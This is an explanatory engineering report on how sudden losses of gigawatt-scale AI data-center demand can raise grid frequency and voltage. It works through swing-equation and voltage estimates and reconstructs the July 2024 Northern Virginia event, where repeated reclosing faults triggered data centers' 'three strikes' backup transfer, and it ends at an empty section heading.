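# Grid stability risks of abruptly dropping gigawatt-scale data-center load

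## Why a grid can be disturbed by losing demand

Data centers can stop drawing power from the electric grid within seconds. When many do so together, generation exceeds demand (which engineers call "load"), and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. This has happened in Virginia at least three times since 2024. In the largest case, on July 22, 2026, about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared without warning, according to PJM, which operates the grid there. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

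The grid withstood each of these accidental losses of demand. In an emergency, a government might one day want to cause a similar loss deliberately by ordering utilities to cut off AI data centers all at once. This could cause outages for other customers, even though grid operators themselves cut demand to prevent blackouts. The risk depends on how much load is cut, how fast, and where, and on the state of the rest of the grid at that moment.

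### Balance and frequency

Wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce at every instant what customers consume. American grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction and back again in a cycle that repeats nominally 60 times a second. This rate, 60 hertz (Hz), is the grid's frequency. In a conventional power plant, a turbine turns a heavy generator, whose speed sets the frequency. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a US national laboratory's guide for non-specialists, describes frequency as a measure of the balance between supply and demand.

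When a power plant fails, the remaining generators have to carry the same load, and they slow down as they give up some of their rotational energy to do it. Losing load makes the generators speed up, because the turbines push as hard as before against less resistance. A car speeds up for the same reason if it loses its trailer on a level road and the driver keeps the same pressure on the accelerator.

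Inertia and automatic controls limit the rise. Inertia is the energy stored in the rotation of heavy spinning machines, and it prevents their speed from changing instantly. Within seconds, controls at the power plants detect the higher speed and reduce output. Denholm and colleagues describe the classic mechanical version, in which a pair of spinning balls swings outward and partly closes the steam valve. Engineers call this automatic correction primary frequency response. It works only as far as the running generators can still reduce output, a margin known as foot room, and a plant already running at its minimum has none.

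All the conventional generators on a connected grid turn in step, held together by electromagnetic forces that Denholm and colleagues draw as chains between the machines. A generator that starts to run ahead sends out more power, which holds it back, so a surplus of power anywhere soon speeds up every machine. A group of grids that runs in step is called an interconnection. The contiguous United States has three main ones, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016). The Eastern Interconnection covers the country east of the Rocky Mountains and a portion of northern Texas, the Western runs from the Rockies to the Pacific, and the third covers most of Texas.

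Only small direct-current links join the three interconnections, and these carry no inertia and have essentially no effect on frequency. Each interconnection therefore has to absorb its own losses. Texas has the smallest, so losing the same number of megawatts changes its frequency more. Distance gives little protection within an interconnection. The July 2026 loss began with a fault on one line in Northern Virginia, and instruments recorded a frequency spike across the whole Eastern Interconnection, according to *Large Load Risk*, an article by the chief engineer of the Texas regional reliability body (Henry, 2026).

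The grid tolerates only small changes in frequency. In most of the country, relays start disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid when the frequency falls to 59.5 Hz, less than 1% below normal. If the frequency rises too far, generators may disconnect instead. *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, states that a generator's frequency protection must normally leave it running up to 60.5 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection and 60.6 Hz in the others. Above that, generators may shut down after a delay to protect themselves. A few shutdowns would help, since the grid has too much generation at that point. But if too many generators shut down, the surplus becomes a shortage, the frequency falls, and relays begin to disconnect customers, so losing demand can end in a blackout.

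### Voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Frequency is practically the same across an interconnection, but voltage varies by substation, depending on the power flowing through nearby lines and on the surrounding equipment. Engineers usually state voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.00 is nominal and 1.07 is 7% high.

Voltage drops along a heavily loaded line. Utilities compensate partly with capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but supports voltage. When a large load suddenly disconnects, the lines carry less current and the voltage drop shrinks, but the capacitor banks stay connected. The voltage then stays too high until operators or automatic controls disconnect some of the banks.

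High voltage can damage equipment and cause protective devices to disconnect more load or generation, which makes the original disturbance larger. Because the effect is local, the location of a cut matters as well as its size. Losing two gigawatts of demand in a single county would raise the shared frequency about as much as losing two gigawatts across the eastern states, but it would disturb local voltage far more. NERC therefore advises planners to determine both a local and a system-wide limit on the sudden change in demand that their area can withstand. According to its guideline, a drop beyond certain thresholds can trigger cascading outages within seconds or less.

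### Operators, utilities and regulators

The United States has more than 60 balancing authorities, which keep its grids in balance, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*. Some are utilities. In the regions that account for about two-thirds of the nation's load, the balancing authorities are independent grid operators, which direct power plants but own neither plants nor lines. One of these operators, PJM, covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to EIA. Another, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), covers the whole Texas interconnection.

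Utilities own the wires and switches. Dominion Energy is the main utility involved in the Virginia events. When a grid operator needs load removed, it tells the utilities how much, and they disconnect the circuits. Grid operators and utilities are both subject to reliability standards. NERC writes and enforces these standards across North America, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Most of FERC's authority over electricity markets does not extend to ERCOT's territory, but its reliability regulation does.

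### Faults and reclosing

The Virginia losses followed faults, which are events such as short circuits or broken wires. During a short circuit, current surges into the damaged spot and voltage drops sharply in the surrounding area. Relays, which measure current and voltage, detect this and signal circuit breakers at the ends of the line to open. The damaged line is disconnected and voltage elsewhere recovers, usually within a tenth of a second of the start of the fault. Engineers call a fault "normally cleared" when the protection has worked as designed, and such faults are routine on a large grid.

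Most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning arcs across an insulator, or a branch touches a wire and drops away, and the line is sound once the current stops. Utilities therefore set breakers to close again automatically after a short wait, which restores most lines without a crew visit. If the cause is still there, reclosing starts a new short circuit, the breakers open again, and nearby customers see another voltage dip. After a set number of attempts, the controls leave the line out of service. One broken component can produce a series of dips, as happened in July 2024 before about 1,500 MW of data-center load disconnected from the grid.

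Equipment that stays connected to the grid through a brief voltage dip is said to "ride through" it. A lamp, for example, flickers but stays on. Many data centers are instead designed to switch immediately to their own batteries, flywheels or generators, a step known as backup transfer.

### Why planners prepared for the opposite problem

A single failure at a power plant can take a thousand megawatts or more off the grid without warning. Operators have long kept spare generation ready for the worst such loss, with systems that automatically disconnect customers as a last resort. Load used to be spread across so many separate devices that no ordinary event would switch off a gigawatt at once. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, NERC's January 2025 review of the first big load loss in Virginia, reports that the industry planned for large losses of generation but not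 for simultaneous losses of load that large.

Engineers already knew that some loads react to faults. NERC's 2026 guideline gives the example of home air conditioners, whose controls shut them down after a fault and restart them 10 to 20 minutes later, and it says that motor drives in factories and large commercial buildings also commonly stop. But those loads were less concentrated than the new ones. *Introduction to the Large Loads Task Force, Data Needs, and Flexibility* (2026), from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, says the new customers differ in that they draw hundreds of megawatts or more, stand close together, and connect to the grid through power electronics.

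A power supply with a programmed threshold acts in a fraction of a cycle, and every unit with the same setting acts at the same moment. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by data-center power-system designer Shalin Savalia, traces the simultaneous disconnections to reference designs that the industry copied from campus to campus. Savalia adds that nobody had coordinated those settings with the utilities' reclosing practice. This is one engineer's reading, but it fits the record. By September 2025, NERC and its members had analysed several events in which large loads unexpectedly cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW. Planning studies had not predicted the losses of computing load that NERC has examined since 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary. NERC now advises balancing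 authorities to identify their most severe load contingency, as they already do for generators, and to account for it in the reserves they hold.

### How large the loads are

A single AI campus can now draw as much power as a large power plant produces. The research group Epoch AI put the biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW in late November 2026, followed by an Amazon campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch's figures cover only the capacity of the computing hardware. Cooling and other overhead add 20–50%, while actual consumption typically averages 60–80% of capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 would draw roughly 900 to 1,500 MW on an average day. If a campus runs its own generators, it draws less than that from the grid, so the grid has less demand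 to lose.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of computing capacity in 2028. The 99 sites Epoch tracks, a few of them outside the United States, have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including overhead. No single interconnection would have to absorb the loss of all that capacity. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and according to Epoch about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

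Northern Virginia poses a different problem because many separately owned buildings share one stretch of grid. Dominion's data-center customers reached a combined peak of 4 GW in 2025, according to a letter to PJM from Blackwell (2026), who directs the utility's data-center practice. That is about a sixth of Dominion's all-time peak of 24,678 MW (JoJack, 2026). Blackwell also describes the Virginia market as larger than the next five U.S. markets combined. Contracts with customers already connected allow for 9.8 GW, well above what they use. Slides on the Virginia market that Bolthouse and Barber (2026) prepared for a local conservation group give a later, rougher figure of about 5,500 MW of data-center load in May 2026.

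Demand in this cluster hardly varies. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) gives a load factor of about 90%, meaning that average demand is nine-tenths of the peak. Other customers use much less at night, so a data-center cut of the same size would remove a larger share of the grid's total demand then. Seven of Dominion's 54 data-center customers account for 72% of the demand, so a few companies control most of it.

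### Three ways for the load to disappear

A grid operator who sees 1,000 MW of demand vanish cannot tell why from the frequency alone. The data centers may have switched themselves to backup power after their equipment sensed a disturbance, in which case the servers are still running. NERC calls this a customer-initiated load reduction and reserves "load loss" for customers who lose service because part of the grid has failed. In the broader sense, load loss is any sudden fall in demand on the grid, which includes transfers to backup power even if the servers keep running.

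A utility may instead have opened its breakers. Utilities do this when an operator orders them to shed load in a shortage, where losing demand offsets the imbalance, but opening the same breakers on a balanced grid creates one. Even in a shortage, shedding too much load can drive frequency and voltage too high, according to NERC's guideline, which recommends dividing large loads into blocks that utilities can disconnect separately. Opening a breaker also doesn't stop the computing immediately, because a site with working batteries and generators keeps running until they run out.

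The remaining possibility is that software has stopped the computation. The building stays connected, but the chips go idle and most of their demand disappears. Whoever controls the software can do this instantly or spread it over an hour, whereas a breaker drops all the load behind it at once. It can also happen unintentionally. Some computing jobs run across several distant data centers, and NERC reports that a voltage dip at one of them can interrupt the shared job and drop demand at all of them together, including sites where the voltage never moved. A planner who looks for vulnerable load only near a fault would miss those sites. NERC describes this cause as newly identified and not well documented.

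## Calculating how far frequency and voltage rise

After a sudden loss of load, frequency initially rises at a rate that depends on inertia, because no control has acted yet. Its peak depends on how far the remaining generators cut their output. Simple arithmetic gives a usable estimate of both. Voltage is harder to estimate because it depends on the local network, but a short formula shows which quantities matter most.

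### How fast frequency starts to rise

Engineers use the swing equation to calculate how fast frequency rises at first. In its simplest form it is:

initial rate of change = ΔP × 60 / (2 × E)

The result is in hertz per second. ΔP is the lost load in MW, 60 is the nominal frequency in Hz, and E is the energy stored in all the machines turning in step, in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). The formula includes a 2 because the energy of a rotating mass grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% rise in speed takes about 2% more energy. The rate doubles if the lost load doubles and halves if the stored energy doubles.

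Engineers find E by adding up the energy stored in the machines that are running. Each machine has an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which its stored energy could supply its full rated output. *Inertia* (2018, last revised December 2024), a paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, gives the example of a 200 MW unit with a constant of 3 seconds, which stores 600 MW·s. Nuclear units in Texas have constants of about 3.8 to 5.1 seconds and coal units 2.4 to 5.2. Wind, solar and battery plants connect through power electronics and add nothing to the total.

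The total therefore changes with the weather and the hour. In Texas it usually reaches its yearly low in the early hours of a spring morning, when demand is low and wind supplies much of it. The lowest value ERCOT has recorded was 109,000 MW·s in March 2021, and the low for 2024 was 130,000 MW·s. With 130,000 MW·s, if 5,000 MW of load were lost, the frequency would initially rise at 5,000 × 60 / (2 × 130,000), or 1.15 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take about half a second to pass 60.6 Hz, where generators in Texas may begin to disconnect.

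The equation also applies to lost generation if the sign is reversed, so it can be checked against ERCOT's simulations of losing its two largest generating units, 2,805 MW together. ERCOT estimated that with 99,000 MW·s of stored energy, the frequency would fall from 59.7 to 59.3 Hz in 0.416 seconds, an average of 0.96 Hz per second. The equation gives 0.85 Hz per second, about 12% lower.

The Eastern Interconnection stores far more energy than the Texas grid. PJM, which covers only part of the interconnection, was serving about 100,000 MW just before the July 2026 loss. If we assume that 300,000 MW of machines were running with an average inertia constant of 4 seconds, E would be 1.2 million MW·s. A 5,000 MW loss of load would then start the frequency rising at 0.125 Hz per second, about a ninth of the Texas rate. That would give controls that need several seconds time to act.

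The swing equation treats the loss as instantaneous. If the same load disappears over half a minute, generators start cutting output before all of it is gone, so frequency never rises as fast as calculated.

### Where the rise stops

A governor is the control that adjusts a turbine's power according to its speed. Its main setting is the droop, the percentage change in frequency that would move the plant across its whole range of output. A common value is 5%, which is 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. With that setting, a rise of 0.1 Hz cuts a plant's output by a thirtieth of its capacity, or about 17 MW for a 500 MW plant. Every governor responds to the same frequency, so hundreds of plants can share the correction without communication between them.

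As frequency rises, governors cut more generation, and the rise ends when the total cut equals the lost load. Turbines take several seconds to respond, so frequency overshoots before falling back to a steady level above 60 Hz, called the settling frequency. Under droop control alone, frequency cannot settle at exactly 60 Hz, because every plant would then return to its original output and the surplus would reappear.

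*Frequency Control Requirements for Reliable Interconnection Frequency Response* (Eto, Undrill and colleagues, 2018), written for FERC, is the most careful public study of this balance, but it covers the opposite case, a sudden loss of generation. It simulated such losses with the industry's own models of turbines and governors. Frequency stopped falling when the remaining plants had added as much power as was lost. The study also found that many plants have to respond, because each can change its output only slightly in the time available. Gas turbines are among the fastest, and they can raise output by a few percent of their capacity in 5 to 8 seconds. If plants can cut output about as fast, and the average cut is 5% of capacity, absorbing a 5,000 MW loss of load takes 100,000 MW of responding plants.

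Two other effects alter the result. Governors do not respond to very small frequency changes, typically up to a few hundredths of a hertz, so that they do not adjust the turbine constantly. Because of this range, called the deadband, governors counteract a small disturbance less than its size would suggest. Some loads, such as ordinary motors, also draw more power as frequency rises, which uses up part of the surplus, but Eto and colleagues warn that this effect may be disappearing.

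Slower central control then brings frequency back to 60 Hz over several minutes, as the grid operator's computers send new output targets to selected plants. This took about 4 minutes after the July 2024 loss in Virginia, according to NERC, and 12 minutes 30 seconds after a December 2022 loss in Texas, according to Conto (2025), in *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs*.

The governors' response has to last until central control takes over, but at some plants it may not. Eto and colleagues describe plant controllers that return output to its schedule regardless of frequency. Such a controller withdraws the extra power too early after a loss of generation. After a loss of load, it would raise output again while the grid still had a surplus, and frequency would start to climb again. Owners can prevent this by setting the controller to take frequency into account.

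### When foot room runs out

Droop makes the response proportional: twice the lost load produces roughly twice the rise. This holds only while the responding plants have foot room.

Suppose a grid has 130,000 MW·s of stored energy, and its plants cut output by 680 MW for each 0.1 Hz rise in frequency, with 3,000 MW of foot room. After a loss of 2,000 MW of load, the frequency settles at about 60.3 Hz. After a loss of 5,000 MW, the plants reach their minimum output at about 60.44 Hz, with 2,000 MW of surplus remaining. With enough foot room, the frequency would have settled at about 60.7 Hz. Instead, the surplus keeps raising it by about 0.46 Hz per second. Unless motors or some other control absorb the surplus, the frequency reaches 61.8 Hz about three seconds after the plants hit their minimum, and generators may then disconnect immediately.

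Eto and colleagues conclude that the reserves held against a loss of generation must exceed the expected loss. By the same logic, foot room must exceed the load that might disappear, and it is smallest when demand is low. At the Texas grid's lowest-inertia hour of 2024, total load was 37,297 MW and plants without inertia produced the equivalent of 68% of it, according to ERCOT. Conventional plants were therefore supplying about 12,000 MW. To absorb a 5,000 MW loss of load by themselves, they would have had to cut their output by about 40% in seconds, and some would have reached their minimum output before cutting that much.

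Wind, solar and battery plants could instead make much of the needed cut in output. They connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters, which need spare capacity to raise output but not to lower it. A battery can also switch from supplying power to charging. Whether these plants respond depends on how they are programmed. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) repeats the regulator's earlier finding that some inverter-based plants are not set up to support frequency or voltage during a disturbance. Such plants may reduce output or disconnect, which can help against a surplus, but nobody controls how much power they remove.

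### When high frequency may disconnect generators

In the same order, FERC approved two NERC standards that set how long a generator must stay connected at an abnormal frequency. *PRC-024-4* covers the protection settings of conventional generators and some older types of wind turbine. *PRC-029-1* covers plants that connect through inverters, and took effect on October 1, 2026, according to HSI's *Understanding NERC PRC-029-1 and PRC-030-1*. The table gives the minimum times.

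| Frequency | Conventional, Eastern | Conventional, Texas | Inverter-based, all three interconnections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5 Hz | about 10 minutes | no limit | no limit |
| 61.0 Hz | about 110 seconds | 9 minutes | no limit |
| 61.6 Hz | about 15 seconds | 30 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| Above 61.8 Hz | none | none | none |

The 9-minute limit in Texas starts at 60.6 Hz. The Eastern times come from a formula that steadily shortens the permitted time as frequency rises. Even where the minimum time is "none", a relay has to measure frequency, typically for 50 to 100 milliseconds, before it acts.

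Generators are allowed to disconnect after these times, though many will stay on longer and some may disconnect sooner. NERC exempts the protection on auxiliary equipment inside a power plant, and owners of older inverter-based plants can obtain exemptions where the hardware cannot comply. Conto reports that two thermal generators totaling 112 MW disconnected in the Texas event of December 2022, although the frequency never went above 60.235 Hz. The faults on nearby lines, rather than the frequency, may have caused them to disconnect.

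The lower thresholds leave time for central control to act. If the frequency in Texas settles at 60.7 Hz, it has to fall below 60.6 Hz within nine minutes, which is feasible if enough plants can still reduce their output. Above 61.8 Hz, operators have no time to act.

### Estimates from recorded losses

Engineers can roughly estimate an interconnection's stiffness by dividing the load lost in a real event by the resulting rise in frequency. They usually state it in MW per 0.1 Hz.

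In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia, 1,260 MW of it at once, and frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz. That gives 2,700 to 3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz for the Eastern Interconnection, depending on which load figure is used. In July 2026, about 3,800 MW dropped and frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*), which gives about 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz. It isn't clear how much of that load had dropped by the time of the peak. Dominion's timeline shows 2,970 MW dropping first and the rest about a minute later, and using only the first drop would lower the ratio to 3,200. However, PJM's readings show almost the whole drop within the first minute.

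Texas is much less stiff. The December 2022 event removed about 1,600 MW of load and raised frequency to 60.235 Hz, a ratio of about 680 MW per 0.1 Hz. Subtracting the 112 MW of generation that disconnected in the same event lowers the ratio to about 630. On these figures, the Eastern Interconnection can lose four to six times as much load as Texas for the same rise in frequency.

If the ratios held for larger losses, frequency would peak at about these levels:

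| | Eastern | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| MW per 0.1 Hz | 2,700–4,100 | 630–680 |
| Loss of 5 GW | 60.12–60.19 Hz | 60.7–60.8 Hz |
| Loss of 10 GW | 60.24–60.37 Hz | 61.5–61.6 Hz |
| Loss that reaches the first generator threshold | 13–21 GW (60.5 Hz) | 3.8–4.1 GW (60.6 Hz) |

Losing 10 GW of load would keep frequency in the Eastern Interconnection well below 60.5 Hz. The same loss in Texas would raise frequency to about 61.6 Hz, a level at which conventional generators may disconnect after 30 seconds. The Texas figure assumes that 10 GW of foot room is available. In the lowest-inertia hour of 2024, 10 GW was more than a quarter of the total load in Texas.

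These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They rest on one event in Texas, at 3:50 a.m. in December, and two in Virginia in July, at about 7 p.m. and just before 8 a.m. Different plants were running during these events. The calculation also assumes the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz, although it is always slightly off that value. For a rise of only 0.047 Hz, a starting error of 0.01 Hz would change the ratio by about a fifth.

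A larger loss could raise frequency by less or more than the table suggests. Much of the July 2024 rise may have fallen within the governors' deadband, where they do not respond, which would make the grid look less stiff than it is in a larger event. The higher ratio for 2026 fits that explanation, though two events cannot establish it. But in a low-inertia grid, a large, instantaneous loss can push frequency well past its settling level before governors have responded, and the ratio no longer applies once generators run out of foot room.

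Two official figures provide a check on the Texas estimate. Texas RE, the regional reliability body, lists a required response of at least 412 MW per 0.1 Hz, which applies from 6 to 60 seconds after an event rather than at the peak. If the grid delivered only that much, a loss of about 2,500 MW would raise frequency to 60.6 Hz. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) gives 3,200 MW as the largest loss of load consistent with stable frequency. At the observed ratios, a loss of that size would raise frequency to about 60.5 Hz, a little below the first threshold, so the limit is close to what an operator wanting some margin would choose.

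Eto and colleagues include the frequency recorded in the Eastern Interconnection after a sudden loss of 4,500 MW of generation, an imbalance in the opposite direction from a loss of load.

### How much the voltage rises

A high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is energized, because its conductors act as a long capacitor. It also absorbs reactive power through the magnetic field created by its current, in proportion to the square of that current. A heavily loaded line absorbs more than it produces, and capacitor banks make up the difference. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter, while the line and the capacitor banks produce as much as before. The excess raises the voltage, which in turn increases the capacitors' output. That output grows with the square of the voltage, so at 1.07 per unit it is about 14% above normal.

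For a modest change at a single substation, engineers use this approximation:

ΔV / V ≈ (R × ΔP + X × ΔQ) / V²

The left side is the fractional rise in voltage. On the right, V is the voltage in kilovolts, ΔP is the drop in real power demand in MW, and ΔQ is the drop in reactive power demand in MVAR. R and X are the grid's resistance and reactance in ohms, as seen from the substation. Reactance is the opposition that magnetic fields present to alternating current. On transmission networks X is commonly about ten times R, so losing a megavar of reactive demand raises the voltage much more than losing a megawatt of real demand.

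The current that flows into a short circuit indicates how large R and X are, since a strong grid has little impedance and feeds a large current. The July 2026 fault drew 28.8 kiloamperes on a 230 kV line, according to Wharton, which corresponds to an impedance of roughly 4.6 ohms. If X is 4.6 ohms and R is 0.46 ohms, and data centers drawing 1,500 MW and 490 MVAR all disconnect at that point, the voltage rises by (0.46 × 1,500 + 4.6 × 490) / 230², or 5.6%. The reactive part accounts for about three-quarters of the rise.

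A starting voltage of 1.02 per unit would rise to about 1.08. In July 2024, the highest voltage after a loss of about the same size was 1.07. The close match is partly luck, because the real load was spread over many substations and both the reactive demand and the starting voltage in this example are assumptions. By the same arithmetic, a loss of about 2,200 MW at this one substation would raise its voltage from 1.02 to 1.10 per unit. The approximation becomes inaccurate for much larger losses.

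Nearby generators limit the rise. Each has an automatic voltage regulator, which makes the machine absorb reactive power when voltage is high. In July 2026, one generator close to the lost load shifted its output by 266 MVAR toward absorption, and one farther away shifted by 150 MVAR, according to Wharton. Absorbing 266 MVAR at the substation in the example would lower the voltage by about 2.3%. Generators can absorb only a limited amount, so the rest of the correction comes from disconnecting capacitor banks and connecting reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Some of this switching is automatic and some is manual, and in July 2026 it continued for almost four minutes after the fault.

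Generators may disconnect much sooner at high voltage than at high frequency. Under NERC's PRC-024-4, a conventional generator must stay connected for 1 second at 1.10 per unit, 0.5 seconds at 1.15 and 0.2 seconds at 1.175. At 1.20 it may disconnect immediately. Below 1.10 the requirement covers only the first 4 seconds. Under NERC's PRC-029-1, inverter-based plants must tolerate voltages between 1.05 and 1.10 for 30 minutes, but above 1.10 they may disconnect after 1 second. An operator who needs a minute to switch out a capacitor bank would be too late to prevent that.

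When a generator that was absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further, which puts the next generator at risk. Customers' equipment can also react to the high voltage. In July 2026, high voltage after the first data centers switched to backup power caused more of them to switch, which increased the surplus.

### Where the surplus power goes

When a load drops off, the power it was drawing has to flow somewhere else. Generators across the interconnection reduce their output as the shared frequency rises, and most of them are outside the region that lost the load. Much of the surplus therefore flows to neighboring regions in the first minute, so lines into the affected area carry less power and lines out of the region carry more.

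In the July 2026 event, PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds, according to Wharton. That increase of 3,185 MW equals about 84% of the load PJM lost. Central control then had to reduce generation inside PJM until exports were back on schedule.

If the same share applied to a 10 GW loss in PJM, about 8,400 MW of additional power would flow out over the ties within a minute. Whether the lines could carry it can't be determined by simple arithmetic, because it depends on how heavily they were already loaded. A loss spread across the whole interconnection would shift flows much less, because generators near each lost block of load would absorb more of the surplus. Texas has only small links to the other interconnections, so it could export very little of its surplus.

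### Which limit comes first

In the Eastern Interconnection, local voltage becomes a problem before frequency does when load drops suddenly. Raising frequency to 60.5 Hz would take a loss of roughly 13 to 21 GW, while losing about 2 GW at a single strong substation could raise the voltage there to 1.10 per unit. Likewise, the July 2026 loss raised frequency less than a fifth of the way from 60 to 60.5 Hz, but it raised voltage enough to drive more load off the grid. How much load the East can lose at once therefore depends mainly on how tightly that load is clustered and, for a very large regional loss, also on the lines leading out of the region.

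In Texas, frequency limits how much load the grid as a whole can lose at once. A loss of about 4 GW would raise frequency to the first generator threshold even if the load were spread evenly across the state, and ERCOT's 3,200 MW threshold keeps losses below that. If a smaller loss were concentrated in one part of the network, voltage there might still reach its limit before frequency did.

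## The July 2024 Northern Virginia event

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a small protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Sixteen seconds later, about 1,260 MW of data-center load disconnected from the grid at once, and the total loss reached about 1,500 MW. NERC's January 2025 review is the fullest public record. It gives the time of each fault to the millisecond but does not name the line or the companies. Reuters (2025) reviewed regulatory documents, interviewed about a dozen industry executives, and reported that the failure occurred on Dominion's Ox-Possum line near Fairfax.

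Before July 2024, the record summer demand in Dominion's part of the PJM grid was 21,993 MW, according to Dominion Energy. The lost load was about 7% of that. *Growth of Large Loads* (Lew, 2024) reports that Dominion had connected more than 4 GW of data centers in Northern Virginia since 2019, so much of the area's data-center load probably stayed on the grid or came back within seconds.

### Six short circuits in 82 seconds

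The device was a lightning arrester, which sits between a line's conductor and the ground. It blocks current at normal voltage, but when lightning pushes the voltage far above normal, it conducts the surge safely to earth. This one failed and left a permanent short circuit. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of the evidence on how data centers respond to disturbances, lists the fault as single-phase, meaning that it affected one of the line's three conductors.

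Circuit breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. The controls could then reclose the breakers up to three times at each end. Each attempt caused a new short circuit because the broken arrester was still in place. The two ends reclosed together the first time and separately after that, so there were six faults in all before the controls left the line out of service.

| Dip | Time (p.m.) | Seconds after first dip | Cause | Duration |
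|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:00:23.351 | 0 | Arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 2 | 7:00:23.883 | 0.5 | Both ends reclose | 66 ms |
| 3 | 7:00:39.211 | 15.9 | End A recloses | 58 ms |
| 4 | 7:00:44.630 | 21.3 | End B recloses | 50 ms |
| 5 | 7:01:39.600 | 76.2 | End A recloses | 66 ms |
| 6 | 7:01:45.016 | 81.7 | End B recloses | 59 ms |

During the faults, voltage in the area that lost load fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit. It recovered each time the breakers opened, so the six dips together lasted about a third of a second. The protection system detected and cleared every fault correctly.

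Most of the lasting load loss came with the third dip, at 7:00:39. NERC's text links this dip to the third reclosing attempt, but its table lists the attempt at that time as the second at that end of the line. The two agree if the simultaneous reclosing counts as two attempts.

### How data centers leave the grid and return

Computer power supplies tolerate only very short voltage dips. According to Bauer's NERC slides, *Data Center Event* (2025), data-center designers follow the ITIC tolerance curve, named after the computer-industry council behind it. Cheerla cites guidance that, when a site's settings are unknown, planners should assume it will transfer to backup power if voltage stays below 0.7 per unit for 20 milliseconds. All six dips in July 2024 were much deeper than that and lasted at least twice as long.

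The building's protection system starts the transfer, not the computers, and engineers tune it to keep the computers safe (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers*). Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and a data center cannot run for long without cooling.

An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, keeps the computers running when voltage dips. In a centralized design, each UPS typically handles 2 to 5 MW and draws on a bank of batteries. Other data centers put a small 3 to 4 kW UPS in each rack of servers. Both designs switch to batteries during the dip and switch back automatically once voltage recovers. The batteries last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or to supply the load until a backup generator starts.

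Some sites use rotary units instead. A spinning flywheel keeps a generator turning when the grid supply fails, and a clutch connects a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. A rotary unit disconnects from the grid at the first voltage dip, and staff typically have to switch the load back by hand. One fault lasting a twentieth of a second can therefore take such a site off the grid for hours.

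A brief switch to batteries does the grid little harm. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (*Reliability Impacts of Large Loads*, 2026) note that a temporary fall in demand during a severe dip may even help. They are more concerned with whether the facility predictably returns to its earlier consumption.

In July 2024 much of the load did not come back, which could not be explained by battery systems that return load to the grid automatically. NERC then talked to the data-center owners and to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and learned about a control scheme that counts voltage dips.

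If the scheme detects a set number of dips within a set time, it moves the data center to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. The typical setting is three dips in one minute, which Bauer summarizes as "3 strikes". Owners can add the scheme to centralized or rack-level battery systems. It is presumably meant to stop a site from repeatedly returning to a failing supply, since each transfer uses some of the battery's charge.

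### Why the third dip removed 1,260 MW

The first three dips came within 16 seconds. The typical setting transfers a site to backup power after three dips within one minute, so all affected sites with that setting reached the threshold simultaneously at the third dip. About 1,260 MW of load moved to backup power and stayed off the grid for hours. In a centralized design, that load equals the full capacity of at least 250 UPS units.

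A small change by either the utility or the data centers would have avoided most of the load loss. If the utility's controls had stopped after the first reclosing attempt, the data centers' equipment would have counted only two voltage dips. However, stopping then would have ruled out later attempts, which may succeed when the first one fails. NERC advises utilities to consider voltage-sensitive load when they configure reclosing.

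The data centers could also have used a less sensitive count, such as a threshold of five dips in a minute, since no one-minute period contained more than four. Cheerla reports that facilities have since changed their settings, for example to count only dips that last longer than six cycles (100 milliseconds) and fall below 0.85 per unit. The longest dip in July 2024 lasted 66 milliseconds, so none of the six would have counted under those settings.

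NERC based its explanation on the timing and on what the owners told it, and evidence from other events supports it. Virginia lost load again in February 2025, and PJM also puts that loss at about 1,500 MW. Cheerla reports that most of it again followed the third dip. A site in Ohio went through four dips without reducing its load because its controls counted them differently. Cheerla also notes that data centers at the same location responded differently in July 2024. They would have had much the same voltage, so the difference probably came from their equipment and settings.

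NERC attributes most of the loss to the count but does not break down the remaining 240 MW or so. Rotary units that disconnected at the first dip may account for part of it.

### Effects on the grid

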